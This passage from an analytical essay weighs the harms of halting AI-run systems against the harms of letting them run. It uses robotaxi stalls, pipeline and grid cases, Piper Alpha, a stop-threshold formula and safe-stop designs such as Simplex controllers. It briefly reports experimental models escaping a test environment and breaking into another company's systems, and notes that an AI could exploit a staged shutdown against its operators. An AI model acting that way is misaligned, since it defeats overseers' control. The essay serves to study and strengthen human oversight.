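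In its filing, Waymo counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without help. It says that more than 96 per cent of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and that some had other causes, such as heavy traffic. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this can't be right if only 829 were there, so it probably counted stops as cars. SFCTA also reports that somebody had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. That is just under 4 per cent of 1,593, which is consistent with Waymo's 96 per cent.

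The average doesn't show how serious individual stops were. According to SFCTA, one Waymo car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, but a count of stops over two minutes gives that stop the same weight as a three-minute stop on an empty side street. Other Waymo cars got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, one of which was the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the phone with it, on a day when 911 calls were up 40 per cent. These figures come from a Fast Company investigation that GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* summarises. Waymo told regulators it knew of only two cars that emergency workers had moved themselves. But Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, complained that her colleagues were "becoming a default roadside assistance for these vehicles",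 Gioino reports.

Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day in most places. Few passengers can have suffered much from the suspension, since San Francisco has buses, ordinary taxis and human drivers on ride-hailing apps. In the terms of the fourth premise, people could easily do without the AI's work. The serious harm fell on people waiting for an ambulance or a fire engine, and another way to get a ride would not have helped them.

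The suspension went fairly well because the software was still running. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. If somebody had shut off the driving software at 5:55, the cars would have stayed in the intersections until a person came for each one. The blackout complicated the return because it had also cut power to some of Waymo's facilities. The company had begun calling cars back for that reason at about 3 p.m.

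Waymo has since added alerts for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, and a way to tell its cars that a whole area has lost power. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Cyprus Mail that regulators should also demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. That seems reasonable, because an earthquake could knock out the lights, roads and phone network at the same time.

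Later incidents had different causes. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that during holiday gridlock in July 2026, Waymo cars idled until their batteries ran flat and blocked traffic for hours. A robotaxi waiting in a jam keeps using power, so its ability to move out of the way has a time limit, much like the steam at Torrance, and a software update can't move the car once the battery is flat.

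On November 18, heavy rain flooded streets in the Bay Area and several more cars got stuck, Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. This time Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. It paused the service at around 11 a.m. Withdrawing cars before a storm is much easier than rescuing them during one, but operators can only do it if someone has forecast the trouble.

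### Fuel in the pipe and none at the pump

A robotaxi company can stop its service for a day and lose little except fares. A fuel pipeline can also be stopped safely, since petrol can sit in a closed pipe for a long time, but the pipeline's customers run out of fuel.

The Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel 5,500 miles from Texas to New Jersey and supplies almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. On May 7, 2021, employees found a ransom note on a computer. Criminals had encrypted files on the company's business network. As far as anyone knew, they hadn't reached the separate system that controls the pumps and valves, but the company shut the pipeline down in case they did. No AI was involved. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told the Senate that the shutdown began at 5:55 a.m. and that staff had confirmed the whole pipeline was closed by 6:10.

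After those fifteen minutes, there were no normal deliveries for more than five days. The company restarted the pipeline on the evening of May 12, and supplies took several more days to recover. Thousands of filling stations ran dry, partly because frightened drivers rushed to fill their tanks. A halt can increase demand for a service as well as cut its supply, so an estimate of the shortage based on an ordinary week's consumption will be too low.

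During the shutdown, Colonial ran one of its smaller lines by hand for a limited time, using fuel already in storage. A year later, the US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration alleged that the company had failed to plan adequately for restarting the pipeline manually, and that this had contributed to the national effects of the shutdown. The agency proposed a penalty of nearly $1 million.

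An emergency order against an AI supplier could leave its customers in much the same position. The model might stop safely within minutes, but how long people go without its work would depend on what plans, if any, others had made years before.

### Switching off the data centre

Cutting power to the building where a model runs can also affect people with no connection to the model. Grid operators have to keep electricity supply equal to demand at every moment. If a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, supply briefly exceeds demand, so the generators speed up and frequency and voltage rise across the grid. Equipment elsewhere may disconnect to protect itself.

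This happened on a modest scale in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability rules, describes it in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025). On the evening of July 10, 2024, a surge protector failed on a 230,000-volt line. Automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect the line, which resulted in six short circuits in 82 seconds, each with a brief voltage dip.

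Data centres have batteries and generators for when the grid's voltage dips. Some of their power supplies switch the computers to backup power after three dips within a minute and leave them there until a person reconnects them. In one incident, the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand within a minute and a half, roughly what one and a half large nuclear reactors produce, because the data centres' own protection disconnected many buildings at once, without any action by a utility.

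The frequency rose only slightly, from 60 hertz to about 60.05. The voltage went up to 7 per cent above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that normally supports it. Nobody lost power, and the computers were probably unaffected. The grid responds to a loss of demand whatever the reason, so an official who cut power to the same buildings to stop an AI would have caused the same rise.

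ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, has since estimated that it could lose about 2,600 megawatts of demand at once before the frequency rose high enough to risk tripping generators. Developers now plan single sites of a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) or more, so an order that shut down three of them in the same second could exceed that limit.

An operator who gets some notice can avoid this problem fairly simply, by reducing the load in steps over several minutes while power stations lower their output. Stopping the software first isn't enough by itself, because idle processors use much less power. Ending a very large training run therefore also removes a lot of demand within seconds, even though the processors stay connected.

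### A power grid with nobody left to run it

In all these cases, the stop ended within days or weeks, and people still knew how to do the work. The hardest case for the fourth premise is a service that everyone needs continuously and that only an AI can still provide.

Suppose a utility lets an AI run a regional power grid. The AI forecasts demand, tells the power stations how much to generate, and opens and closes the switches in 100 substations, the places where lines meet and voltages change. In the first year, a full crew watches the AI and could take over within an hour. But the AI runs the grid better than the crew did, which leaves the crew with nothing to do, so the utility gradually cuts their jobs.

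To run the grid by hand, the utility would need someone at every substation around the clock. With shifts and holidays, that takes five trained people per substation, or 500 in all. Suppose 10 per cent of these people leave each year and the utility replaces none of them. Suppose it also modernises 5 per cent of the remaining old substations each year, with equipment that has no manual controls.

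| Years after handover | Trained people left | Substations they could staff | Substations that still have manual controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 295 | 59 | 77 |
| 10 | 174 | 35 | 60 |
| 20 | 61 | 12 | 36 |

After five years, the utility is mainly short of trained people, and a crash course might fix that. After ten years, it could rehire and retrain everyone and still be unable to operate 40 of its substations by hand, and replacing the equipment needed to do so takes years. The table also understates the problem, because it assumes that the people who stay keep their skills. Someone who last switched a live substation eight years ago is probably slow and may be dangerous.

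The grid changes too. The AI may learn to load the lines closer to their limits, much as the reactor's optimizer moved from 2 °C to 7 °C above target. By the tenth year, the remaining crew would have to take over a grid that reacts faster than the one they trained on.

The utility also needs other services to restore power. Its crews talk by radio or phone, but a mobile mast may have batteries for only a few hours. Their vans need fuel, and fuel pumps run on electricity. Power stations need cooling water, gas and spare parts. In the first year, the companies that supply all of these still have human crews of their own. If those companies have since made the same choice as the utility and use the same AI, an order to halt it stops both the grid and the services needed to restore it. The utility can't send out its crews without phones, and the phone company can't restart until the power is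 back.

This can happen without the AI becoming more dangerous. In the Off-Switch Game, the switch became worthless once $c$, the harm of halting, matched the harm the AI was doing. Here $c$ rises every year, even though the switch still works perfectly. At some point, a sensible operator who discovers that the AI is doing real damage will leave it on because halting it would do at least as much harm.

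This argument is older than modern AI. Its best-known statement comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, who wrote that people would become so dependent on machines that "turning them off would amount to suicide". The computer scientist Bill Joy quoted the passage in his *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He found Kaczynski's crimes appalling but thought the argument deserved an answer.

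Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give the fullest recent version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces that work, the pressure to serve people weakens, and organisations that hold back from replacing people lose out to those that don't. This can happen without any single step being a mistake or any AI seizing control. On this view, the utility's missing crew is one example of a change across society, and people's loss of influence matters more than their loss of skill.

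Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that gradual dependence can lead to permanent loss of control, even without a disaster. They warn that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models. But in their account, delegating a task leads to permanent loss of control only if people also lose the right to take the task back, a replacement for the AI, and institutions able to change the arrangement.

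An obvious objection is that power companies are heavily regulated and aren't allowed to behave like the one in the table. NERC's standards require certified human operators, a way to keep operating if the main control centre is lost, and a plan for restarting the grid after a blackout. Many utilities can also recover these costs from customers through regulator-approved prices, so they face much less of the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

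Manual operation has also worked as a backup. In December 2015, hackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The companies sent people to the substations to close the switches by hand, and most customers had power again within about six hours. The companies then ran parts of their networks without the usual remote control for a long time afterwards.

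The Ukrainian case is good evidence that a manual reserve is worth having, but it doesn't show whether companies will keep one. The distributors had switches that could be worked by hand and staff who remembered how to do it. Regulation doesn't guarantee that companies will keep a reserve, as the allegations against Colonial suggest, and the rules can change. After fifteen years without a halt, a regulator will find it difficult to explain to customers why they should keep paying 500 people to be ready for one.

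Still, the objection is right that stopping doesn't have to become harder over time. In the example, it becomes harder because of two budget decisions: not replacing staff who leave, and buying equipment without manual controls. The utility or its regulator could reverse either decision in any year, though doing so would cost less in the third year than in the thirteenth. Services with no such regulator are more worrying. A company that lets an AI agent handle all its purchasing can dismiss its buyers the same day, and nobody will check whether it could manage without the agent.

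Today's power grids are far from the end of the table. Software adjusts some generators every few seconds and typically works out the cheapest mix of power stations every five minutes, but most of it follows rules that engineers wrote. Machine learning mostly helps with forecasts and advice. People staff the control rooms day and night, and generators have their own governors, which respond to changes in frequency without instructions.

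The operators of the column at Yokkaichi can still take over from the AI, but since it arrived they have had little reason to do the small task of adjusting the two valves themselves.

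## When a hazardous stop is still the better choice

Defenders of shutdown can accept that stopping a refinery or a power grid sometimes hurts people, as long as letting the AI continue would do more harm.

When an AI is out of control, people have good reason to expect that even a hazardous stop will do less harm than letting it run. The harm from a stop is usually limited by the amount of energy in the equipment and the number of people who rely on it. An AI that keeps acting may gain access to more systems and do more damage the longer it runs. Sienicki and Sienicki describe three irreversible outcomes: human extinction, the collapse of civilisation, and the loss of people's influence over their own future. People can usually reverse a mistaken stop, though with some loss, by switching the system back on.

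This argument fits some systems much better than others. An optimizer that wastes feedstock in one reactor can do only limited harm if it keeps running, while halting the AI on a grid that nobody can run by hand could kill a great many people. Someone therefore has to estimate both the harm from stopping and the harm from continuing.

### The threshold for stopping

Let $p$ be the probability that the system will do an amount of harm $H$ unless someone stops it. Let $S$ be the harm of stopping it, including whatever people lose while it is off. On average, carrying on does harm $pH$ and stopping does harm $S$, so people should stop the system when

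$$p > \frac{S}{H}$$

If $H = 1{,}000$, in any unit, the level of suspicion that justifies halting is 0.1 per cent when $S = 1$ and 10 per cent when $S = 100$. If $S$ is above 1,000, nobody should ever press the switch, as in the modified Off-Switch Game when the harm of halting was 25.

Someone who follows this rule will often stop a system that would have done nothing wrong. Suppose $S = 100$ and $p$ is 20 per cent. Four out of five stops will prove unnecessary, but the five together will cause 500 in harm and prevent 1,000.

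Only the harm that stopping would prevent counts as $H$. This may be less than the total harm, for example if an AI agent has already sent some of the payments. If half the harm would happen anyway, $H$ is halved and the threshold doubles.

Delaying a halt keeps the system running, so the risk of harm continues. Suppose the reactor's operators have decided to halt the optimizer, and $S$ will fall from 100 to 1 when the batch finishes in an hour. They should wait if the chance of the harm happening during that hour is below about 10 per cent. Otherwise, they should stop immediately, even though the vessel is full.

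Growing dependence raises the threshold. In this example, $S$ grows tenfold every ten years while $H$ stays at 1,000, and at each date a monitor warns that the AI has a 5 per cent chance of doing the harm.

| Years of use | Harm of stopping, $S$ | Threshold | Better response to the warning | Expected harm of that response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | stop | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1% | stop | 10 |
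| 20 | 100 | 10% | carry on | 50 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 100% | carry on | 50 |

After about 17 years, the operators should leave the AI running after this warning, even though the AI is no safer than before and the warning is just as reliable. That decision is right on the day, but because people let $S$ grow, the same warning is now followed by 50 times as much harm.

False alarms add costs that are easy to leave out of $S$, because staff may start to ignore or disconnect the monitor, as with devices that falsely trip a plant. If each false alarm adds a further cost $F$, stopping is worthwhile when

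$$p > \frac{S+F}{H+F}$$

With $S = 1$ and $F = 4$, the threshold rises from 0.1 to about 0.5 per cent. An unnecessary stop also gives the crew practice in taking over, which could make $F$ negative, but a planned drill gives them the same practice at a time they choose.

### Piper Alpha

People are also less likely to stop a system if they overestimate $S$ or think judging it is somebody else's job. When the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea caught fire on the night of July 6, 1988, the managers of two other platforms had to decide whether to stop production. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005) summarises his findings, and *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) gives more technical detail.

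At about 9:45 p.m., a pump on Piper Alpha tripped. It handled condensate, a liquid that was mainly propane. The operators probably tried to start the spare pump, not knowing that maintenance workers had removed its relief valve and put a loose cover in its place. Condensate leaked out and exploded at about 10 p.m., breaking an oil line.

The Tartan and Claymore platforms were still pumping oil into the pipeline that carried Piper's oil ashore. Piper's emergency shutdown valve seems not to have closed tightly, so some of their oil flowed back to Piper and fed the fire. The burning oil heated Piper's gas pipelines. At 10:20 the gas line from Tartan burst, releasing about 3 tonnes of gas a second at first, and two more burst within the next hour. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, along with two rescuers.

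Tartan began shutting down oil production at about 10:40 and Claymore at about 11. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety, the managers knew that Piper had a problem but not how serious it was, and assumed that someone would tell them if they needed to stop. The explosion had cut off Piper's communications. Steve Rae, an electrician who survived the disaster, says in the National Academies' *The Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon* (2018) that Claymore's manager waited for permission from the company's emergency centre onshore.

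It is less clear how much the cost of stopping influenced the managers. In Reliable Plant's *Managers' competence is key to containing damage during a crisis*, the psychologist Rhona Flin describes "a very strong production culture" on Piper Alpha and points out that restarting a platform can take days. The Conversation's *The oil industry has yet to learn lessons of Piper Alpha* blames Tartan's delay on fear that ordering a shutdown would end a person's career. That is the article's own judgement, and the summary of the inquiry mentions only the wait for instructions. Both explanations could be true, since a manager who expects a stop to be expensive has more reason to wait for permission.

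Rae gives a clearer example of a decision influenced by the cost of stopping. The platform normally shut down for three to six weeks in summer to let crews test its relief valves. In 1988, he says, demand for oil and the cash flow were too high for the operator, Occidental, to consider this, so crews tested the valves while the platform was running. One of them was the valve missing from the spare pump. If Rae is right, Occidental created the conditions for the leak by avoiding a planned stop. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's *Learning from the Piper Alpha accident* (1993) similarly traces the disaster to an accumulation of questionable decisions, most rooted in the organisation and its culture.

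The managers on Tartan and Claymore did not need much evidence to justify stopping. Suppose a needless shutdown of both platforms would have cost £20 million, which is probably too high. The disaster caused an estimated £2 billion of financial losses, so even a 1 per cent chance that continuing would cause such losses was enough to justify stopping, before counting any lives. With a connected platform on fire, the chance that more oil would make things much worse was surely higher. Staying open didn't save the production for long, either. Other nearby platforms shut down afterwards as a precaution, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oil Well Disaster Sparks Calls for Better Safety, Design Changes*.

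An earlier stop might still have failed to save Piper. Macleod and Richardson think that shutting the oil lines sooner would probably have made a difference, but that venting the gas lines almost certainly would not, because they held too much gas. They consider the platform doomed once the first gas line burst, only 20 minutes after the explosion. Rae attributes all 167 deaths to the delay on Claymore and the lack of leadership on Piper, but that puts too much weight on the delay, because many of the victims died from smoke in the living quarters while waiting for instructions to leave. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the managers had a chance to help at little loss and took at least twice as long as the time available.

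### Authority to stop

Many plants now give workers stop-work authority. Anyone who thinks a job is unsafe may stop it without permission, and managers promise not to punish honest mistakes. The person nearest the danger often notices it first, and getting permission can take longer than the process safety time. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* reports that crews on the connected platforms could see Piper burning but didn't feel empowered to stop without instructions from shore. At Yokkaichi, some nervous operators phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI. Stop-work authority would have let them stop it without asking.

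The promise not to punish people matters because a worker who stops production needlessly may otherwise lose their job, while most of the harm from carrying on may fall on other people. Without the promise, that worker will want to be far surer that a stop is needed than the rule requires.

Authority is also of limited use to people who haven't practised using it. The Center for Chemical Process Safety notes that the platform managers had no training in responding to an emergency on another platform, and that nobody had held a full-scale shutdown drill in the three years before the explosion.

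Some dangers develop too fast for even a willing worker to respond, so engineers make those trips automatic. They set the reactor's trip temperature months in advance, when they have time to compare $S$ with $H$, so nobody has to consider the lost batch while the temperature is rising. This works well when one measurement reliably indicates the danger, but poorly for a missing relief valve or an AI whose instructions are individually normal and make no sense together. Plants therefore still need people who are willing to stop a process.

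### Difficulties in using the rule

For advanced AI, nobody knows $S$ or $H$ with any precision. Sienicki and Sienicki deliberately give no probability of extinction, and they point out that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe is not evidence for the whole sequence.

But rough ranges are sometimes enough. If $S$ is between 1 and 10 and $H$ is between 1,000 and 100,000, the threshold is between 0.001 and 1 per cent. A 5 per cent risk is above that whole range, so it justifies stopping. If the estimated risk falls inside the range, better estimates are worth getting, and $S$ is usually easier to measure than $H$. A company can learn a lot about $S$ by switching its AI off for an hour on a quiet day.

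However bad the outcome would be, people need some evidence that this particular system could cause it before they are justified in stopping it. Calling $H$ infinite would make the threshold zero, so the slightest suspicion would justify stopping any AI system, even a spam filter.

Another difficulty is that the company running the system often pays for the stop but not for the harm. Suppose that $S = 10$ and $H = 1{,}000$, so that the threshold for society is 1 per cent. If the company bears all of $S$ but only 2 per cent of $H$, its threshold is 10/20, or 50 per cent. At any risk between 1 and 50 per cent, the company is better off carrying on, even though stopping would be better for society as a whole.

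Tartan seems to fit this pattern, because Texaco ran it and the people in danger were on Occidental's platform. But Occidental also ran Claymore, which stopped even later. Having the same company bear the losses from both stopping and continuing evidently wasn't enough when Claymore's manager thought he needed permission to stop.

One remedy is to give the power to order a stop to someone who wouldn't lose money from it. After Piper Alpha, the British government accepted Cullen's recommendation to move offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator. The energy secretary told Parliament that Cullen had found no evidence that the department put production before safety (Hansard, 1990). The regulator later stopped production on Claymore, by then under a different owner, after five serious leaks in eight weeks, according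 to Energy Voice. It is impossible to know whether that prevented an explosion.

However, an official who bears none of $S$ may stop things too readily. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the Act's power "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency. He is mainly concerned about abuse of government power rather than failing waterworks, but the worry is reasonable because the Act doesn't explicitly require officials to consider the disruption an emergency order would cause. Congress could reduce this risk without removing the power by requiring the official to estimate $S$ before giving the order.

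The argument that stopping is dangerous can also become a standing excuse. It is sometimes true, and a company that wants to keep a system running can repeat it every time somebody proposes a halt. Something similar happened with Piper Alpha's fire pumps, although they were there to fight fires and not to stop production. The pumps sucked in seawater hard enough to injure a diver near the inlets, so the crew took them off automatic start whenever divers were in the water. That was so often that the pumps were on manual most of the time. Macleod and Richardson put the danger zone at about 5 metres, and report that other platforms switched off the automatic start only while divers were working close to the inlets. An audit in 1983 had recommended ending Piper's practice. On the night of the fire, smoke and flames kept the crew from reaching the pumps, and they never started. (They might not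 have helped much, since about half the sprinkler heads in the worst-hit module were blocked.)

The danger to divers was real, but it justified a much narrower precaution. Similarly, a hazard in halting an AI should lead to a specific recommendation, such as waiting two hours until the reactor is empty or first putting a person in charge of the cooling valve. Anyone who argues that a halt is too dangerous should estimate $S$, state the value of $p$ at which they would stop anyway, and explain what they are doing to reduce $S$. If they would not stop at any value of $p$, they are running a system that nobody can stop, and Bainbridge advised against building processes that have no acceptable response to failure.

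### Training runs and working controllers

Stopping an AI system during training usually does very little harm. Developers regularly save copies of the model, so a run that saves one every hour loses at most an hour's work, plus the time it stands idle. If $S$ is 0.01 on the same scale, the threshold is one in 100,000, so the developer should stop the run on a slight suspicion and investigate afterwards.

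A model can do harm before anyone releases it. Reason reports that in July 2026, experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Halting those models at the first sign of trouble would have interrupted a test without cutting off any customer's service.

A halt of a few hours or days would hardly set a developer back against its competitors, but a pause of several months might. Thierer argues that strict rules could leave American companies behind because American law doesn't bind Chinese developers. Most of the loss would fall on the developer and its investors. Someone who believes that falling behind would itself be dangerous can include that danger in $S$, but has to estimate it like any other harm.

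Training and control can overlap. A controller may keep learning while it runs a real distillation column, and a developer may already be using a partly tested model to manage its own computers. So before halting a run, even one labelled as training, the developer should check what equipment and which people depend on it, and warn the grid operator if the run is very large.

The same evidence can therefore justify stopping one copy of a model immediately and another only later. Suppose a developer finds a 1 per cent chance that its model will do serious harm, and $H$ is 1,000 wherever the model runs. The developer should end the model's training run at once. If another copy sets the pumping rates at forty waterworks and $S$ there is 100, the developer should leave that copy on for now and ask the waterworks to send their crews. Once the crews are at the pumps and $S$ has fallen to 1, it should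 halt that copy too.

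## How AI-run systems can be built to stop safely

A developer that suspects something is wrong with a model running waterworks can halt it at once if each site has kept a simple pump controller. If the waterworks decided years earlier not to keep those controllers, the developer has to wait for crews to reach the pumps. Engineers know several ways to provide this kind of backup, and most are older than today's AI.

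### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture combines two controllers and a switch. An advanced controller, which may be a learned program that nobody can fully verify, normally runs the process. Engineers have verified that a much simpler backup controller can keep the process within its limits from any state in a set called the recoverable region. A decision module monitors the process and switches control to the backup before the process leaves that region. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture's original purpose was to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running.

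*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) gives the example of a ground rover whose simple controller only brakes. A rover moving at speed $v$ with a maximum deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop, so it is in the recoverable region whenever the nearest obstacle is further away than that. If it can slow down by 1 metre per second every second, it needs 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second and 8 metres from 4 metres per second. The learned controller can take any action that leaves the rover able to brake in time.

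In the polymer reactor, the simple controller might open the cooling valve to a fixed position that cools the reactor by 0.8 °C per minute. As before, a deviation of $x$ °C grows by $0.1x$ per minute on its own, so this controller can reverse any deviation below 8 °C. Suppose the decision module checks the temperature every half minute. It has to switch early enough that the optimizer can't push the reactor past 8 °C before the next check. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set the margin, based on the fastest possible change and the time between checks. At 8 °C, with the optimizer heating as hard as it can, the temperature rises by 1.8 °C per minute. Over half a minute that is 0.9 °C, so the module switches at 7.1 °C.

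Suppose the reactor is at 7.0 °C when a fault makes the optimizer call for full heating. The module has just checked the temperature and found it acceptable, so the optimizer keeps control until the next check. By then the reactor is at 7.9 °C, and the module switches control to the simple controller. The temperature hardly falls at first because the cooling only just exceeds the heat from the reaction. It takes about 31 minutes to fall to 5 °C and another ten to reach the design temperature.

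If the module had missed that one check, the reactor would have reached 8.8 °C, where the simple controller can no longer bring it back. It would have passed the 10 °C limit about nine minutes later, even with the cooling on, unless the safety system had tripped it first.

The same arrangement makes a deliberate halt safe. If an operator halts the optimizer while the reactor is in the recoverable region, the simple controller can take over. But *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the simple controller and the decision module work correctly. Neither should run on the computer that the stop button turns off.

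The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of the process. If deposits in the cooling jacket reduce the cooling to 0.7 °C per minute, the recoverable region ends at 7 °C and a switch at 7.1 °C comes too late. If the extra unreacted feed instead makes deviations grow by 30 per cent a minute, the region ends at 2.7 °C. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) likewise concludes that how engineers characterise this region constrains the whole switching rule.

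*Neural Simplex Architecture* adds a condition for returning control to the learned controller. In the reactor, the temperature for switching back should be well below 7.1 °C, or control could pass back and forth every minute. After a fault like this one, a person should probably decide whether to switch back.

Use in military aircraft provides good evidence that the principle works, though not with a learned controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes Auto GCAS, which takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and performs a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. F-16 fighters have carried it for more than a decade, but there it overrides a human pilot, and aircraft physics is much better understood than the behaviour of a learned optimizer.

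### A plan for stopping at every step

For a complicated process, engineers may be unable to work out the recoverable region in advance. A predictive safety filter avoids this by calculating a short backup plan at every step. When the optimizer proposes an action $u_{\text{des}}$, the filter looks for a sequence of actions $u_0, \dots, u_{T-1}$ that keeps the process within its limits for $T$ steps and ends in a small set of states known to be safe. Among all such sequences, it chooses the one that minimises

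$$\|u_0 - u_{\text{des}}\|^2$$

The filter then applies $u_0$. If a safe plan can begin with the optimizer's proposal, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter makes the smallest change that allows a safe plan.

*Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) explains that if the calculation fails at the next step, for instance because the computer can't find a solution, the controller can carry on with the previous plan. This is also useful for a halt. Suppose the reactor is at 7 °C and the current plan is to cool at full power for 12 minutes, which brings it to its design temperature. If the plant's basic controllers keep a copy of the plan, they can carry it out even if the optimizer and the filter have both stopped.

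A stored list of valve positions can't correct for unexpected conditions. If the sensor reads half a degree low and the reactor is actually at 7.5 °C, the stored plan leaves it 1.7 °C above its design temperature, because the error more than triples in 12 minutes, and the temperature won't stay there. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* explains that a local controller guarantees safety after the plan ends. For this reactor, the plan has to end with either a working temperature loop or an empty vessel.

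A variant called model predictive shielding takes less computing time because it simulates one fixed backup policy instead of searching for the best plan. If the simulation shows that the backup could not keep the process within its limits after the proposed action, the backup takes over immediately. This method will sometimes reject an action that a better plan could have made safe.

In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even small differences between the real process and the assumed model can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second calculation that always has a solution and steers the process back to states where the filter works. They demonstrate it on numerical examples, which are much weaker evidence than years of use in a plant.

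### Limits on where the optimizer may go

A plant can also make halts safe without a fast switch, by forbidding the optimizer any state in which the fallback would arrive too late. Suppose that deviations grow at a rate $a$ per minute, and that the fallback takes $d$ minutes to arrive and can then cool the reactor by $c$ °C per minute. If nothing cools the reactor in the meantime, the halt is safe only below

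$$x_{\max} = \frac{c}{a}\,e^{-ad}$$

Suppose also that the optimizer would like to run at 7 °C above the design temperature, and that every degree it has to give up costs 0.5 per cent of the yield. (The yield figure is invented.)

| Fallback | Limit for a safe halt (°C) | Yield lost |
|---|---|---|
| Operator in 5 minutes, half cooling | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Operator in 5 minutes, full cooling | 6.1 | 0.5% |
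| Operator in 1 minute, full cooling | 9.0 | none |

Giving the operator manual control of the full cooling recovers three-quarters of the lost yield. Keeping someone at the panel day and night recovers the rest, but it may well cost more than that last half a per cent of yield is worth.

With the extra unreacted feed ($a = 0.3$), the temperature limit in the second row drops to 0.7 °C. The engineers therefore have to limit the feed as well, or recalculate the temperature limit as the feed changes.

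Google gave up some energy savings in its data centres for safety. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) say they kept the AI within a narrower operating range for safety and reliability, which reduced the possible savings, but they don't say by how much. The AI saved about 30 per cent on average. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that an earlier version, which only advised people, had saved around 40 per cent of the cooling energy. The two figures may have different baselines, so the gap between them isn't a reliable measure of the savings lost to the limits. Gamble and Gao also planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Operators should check again that the plant can stop safely each time they widen it.

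Limits can also be too tight. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later project by DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, in which the AI had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. Sometimes these conflicted and left the AI with no permitted action. At other times, they barred the AI from actions that the conventional controller took. The team worked with Trane to relax the constraints.

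Limits can help a controller learn. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* describes a simulation in which a program learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. A filter that kept the cart within bounds also helped the program reach good results in fewer attempts.

### Withdrawing in stages

When nobody is in a hurry, an operator can withdraw an AI system gradually. For the reactor at 7 °C, there might be four stages:

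1. Reduce the optimizer's authority, so that it can lower the temperature and the feed but not raise them.
2. Hold the targets at values that a person has checked, such as 3 °C above the design temperature.
3. Hand over to the operator or a simple controller, while the optimizer keeps running without authority so that the crew can see its estimates.
4. Stop the program.

With full cooling, the reactor takes about eight and a half minutes to cool from 7 °C to 3 °C, longer than the five minutes the operator needs to get ready. If the cooling then failed, she would still have 12 minutes before the reactor reached its limit. If an abrupt cut at 7 °C also stopped the cooling, she would have 3.6 minutes.

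Google's data-centre system has some of these features. Gamble and Gao say it moves automatically to a neutral state if the AI violates a safety constraint, and transfers control smoothly to prevent sudden changes. In the trials with Trane, the effects of a handover could last long after it ended, so Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours of data after each one to keep the previous controller's choices from affecting the comparison. A crew that takes over a cooling plant may similarly spend its first hours dealing with conditions the AI created.

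The drawback of a gradual withdrawal is that the AI keeps some control during the first stages. This is fine if the AI is only due for an update or is wasting a little feedstock. If the optimizer is causing the danger, or an agent is breaking into other companies' computers, eight and a half minutes may be far too long. A system that was deliberately working against its operators could also use the warning against them.

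The AI and the process don't have to stop at the same speed. With a Simplex controller in reserve, the operator can cut off the AI within a second and let the simple controller cool the reactor over the next half hour. She faces a bad choice only if the AI alone can bring the process down safely, because delaying the stop and cutting the AI off abruptly may then both be too dangerous. The plant's builders needed to prevent that situation when they built it.

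### Payments that can be interrupted

A halt can catch a software agent halfway through a job. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent renewing a customer's subscription. The payment company takes the money, but its reply gets lost. The agent sees only that the request has timed out, so it tries again and charges the customer twice. A halt at the same moment would create the same uncertainty, because the customer has paid but the agent hasn't recorded it.

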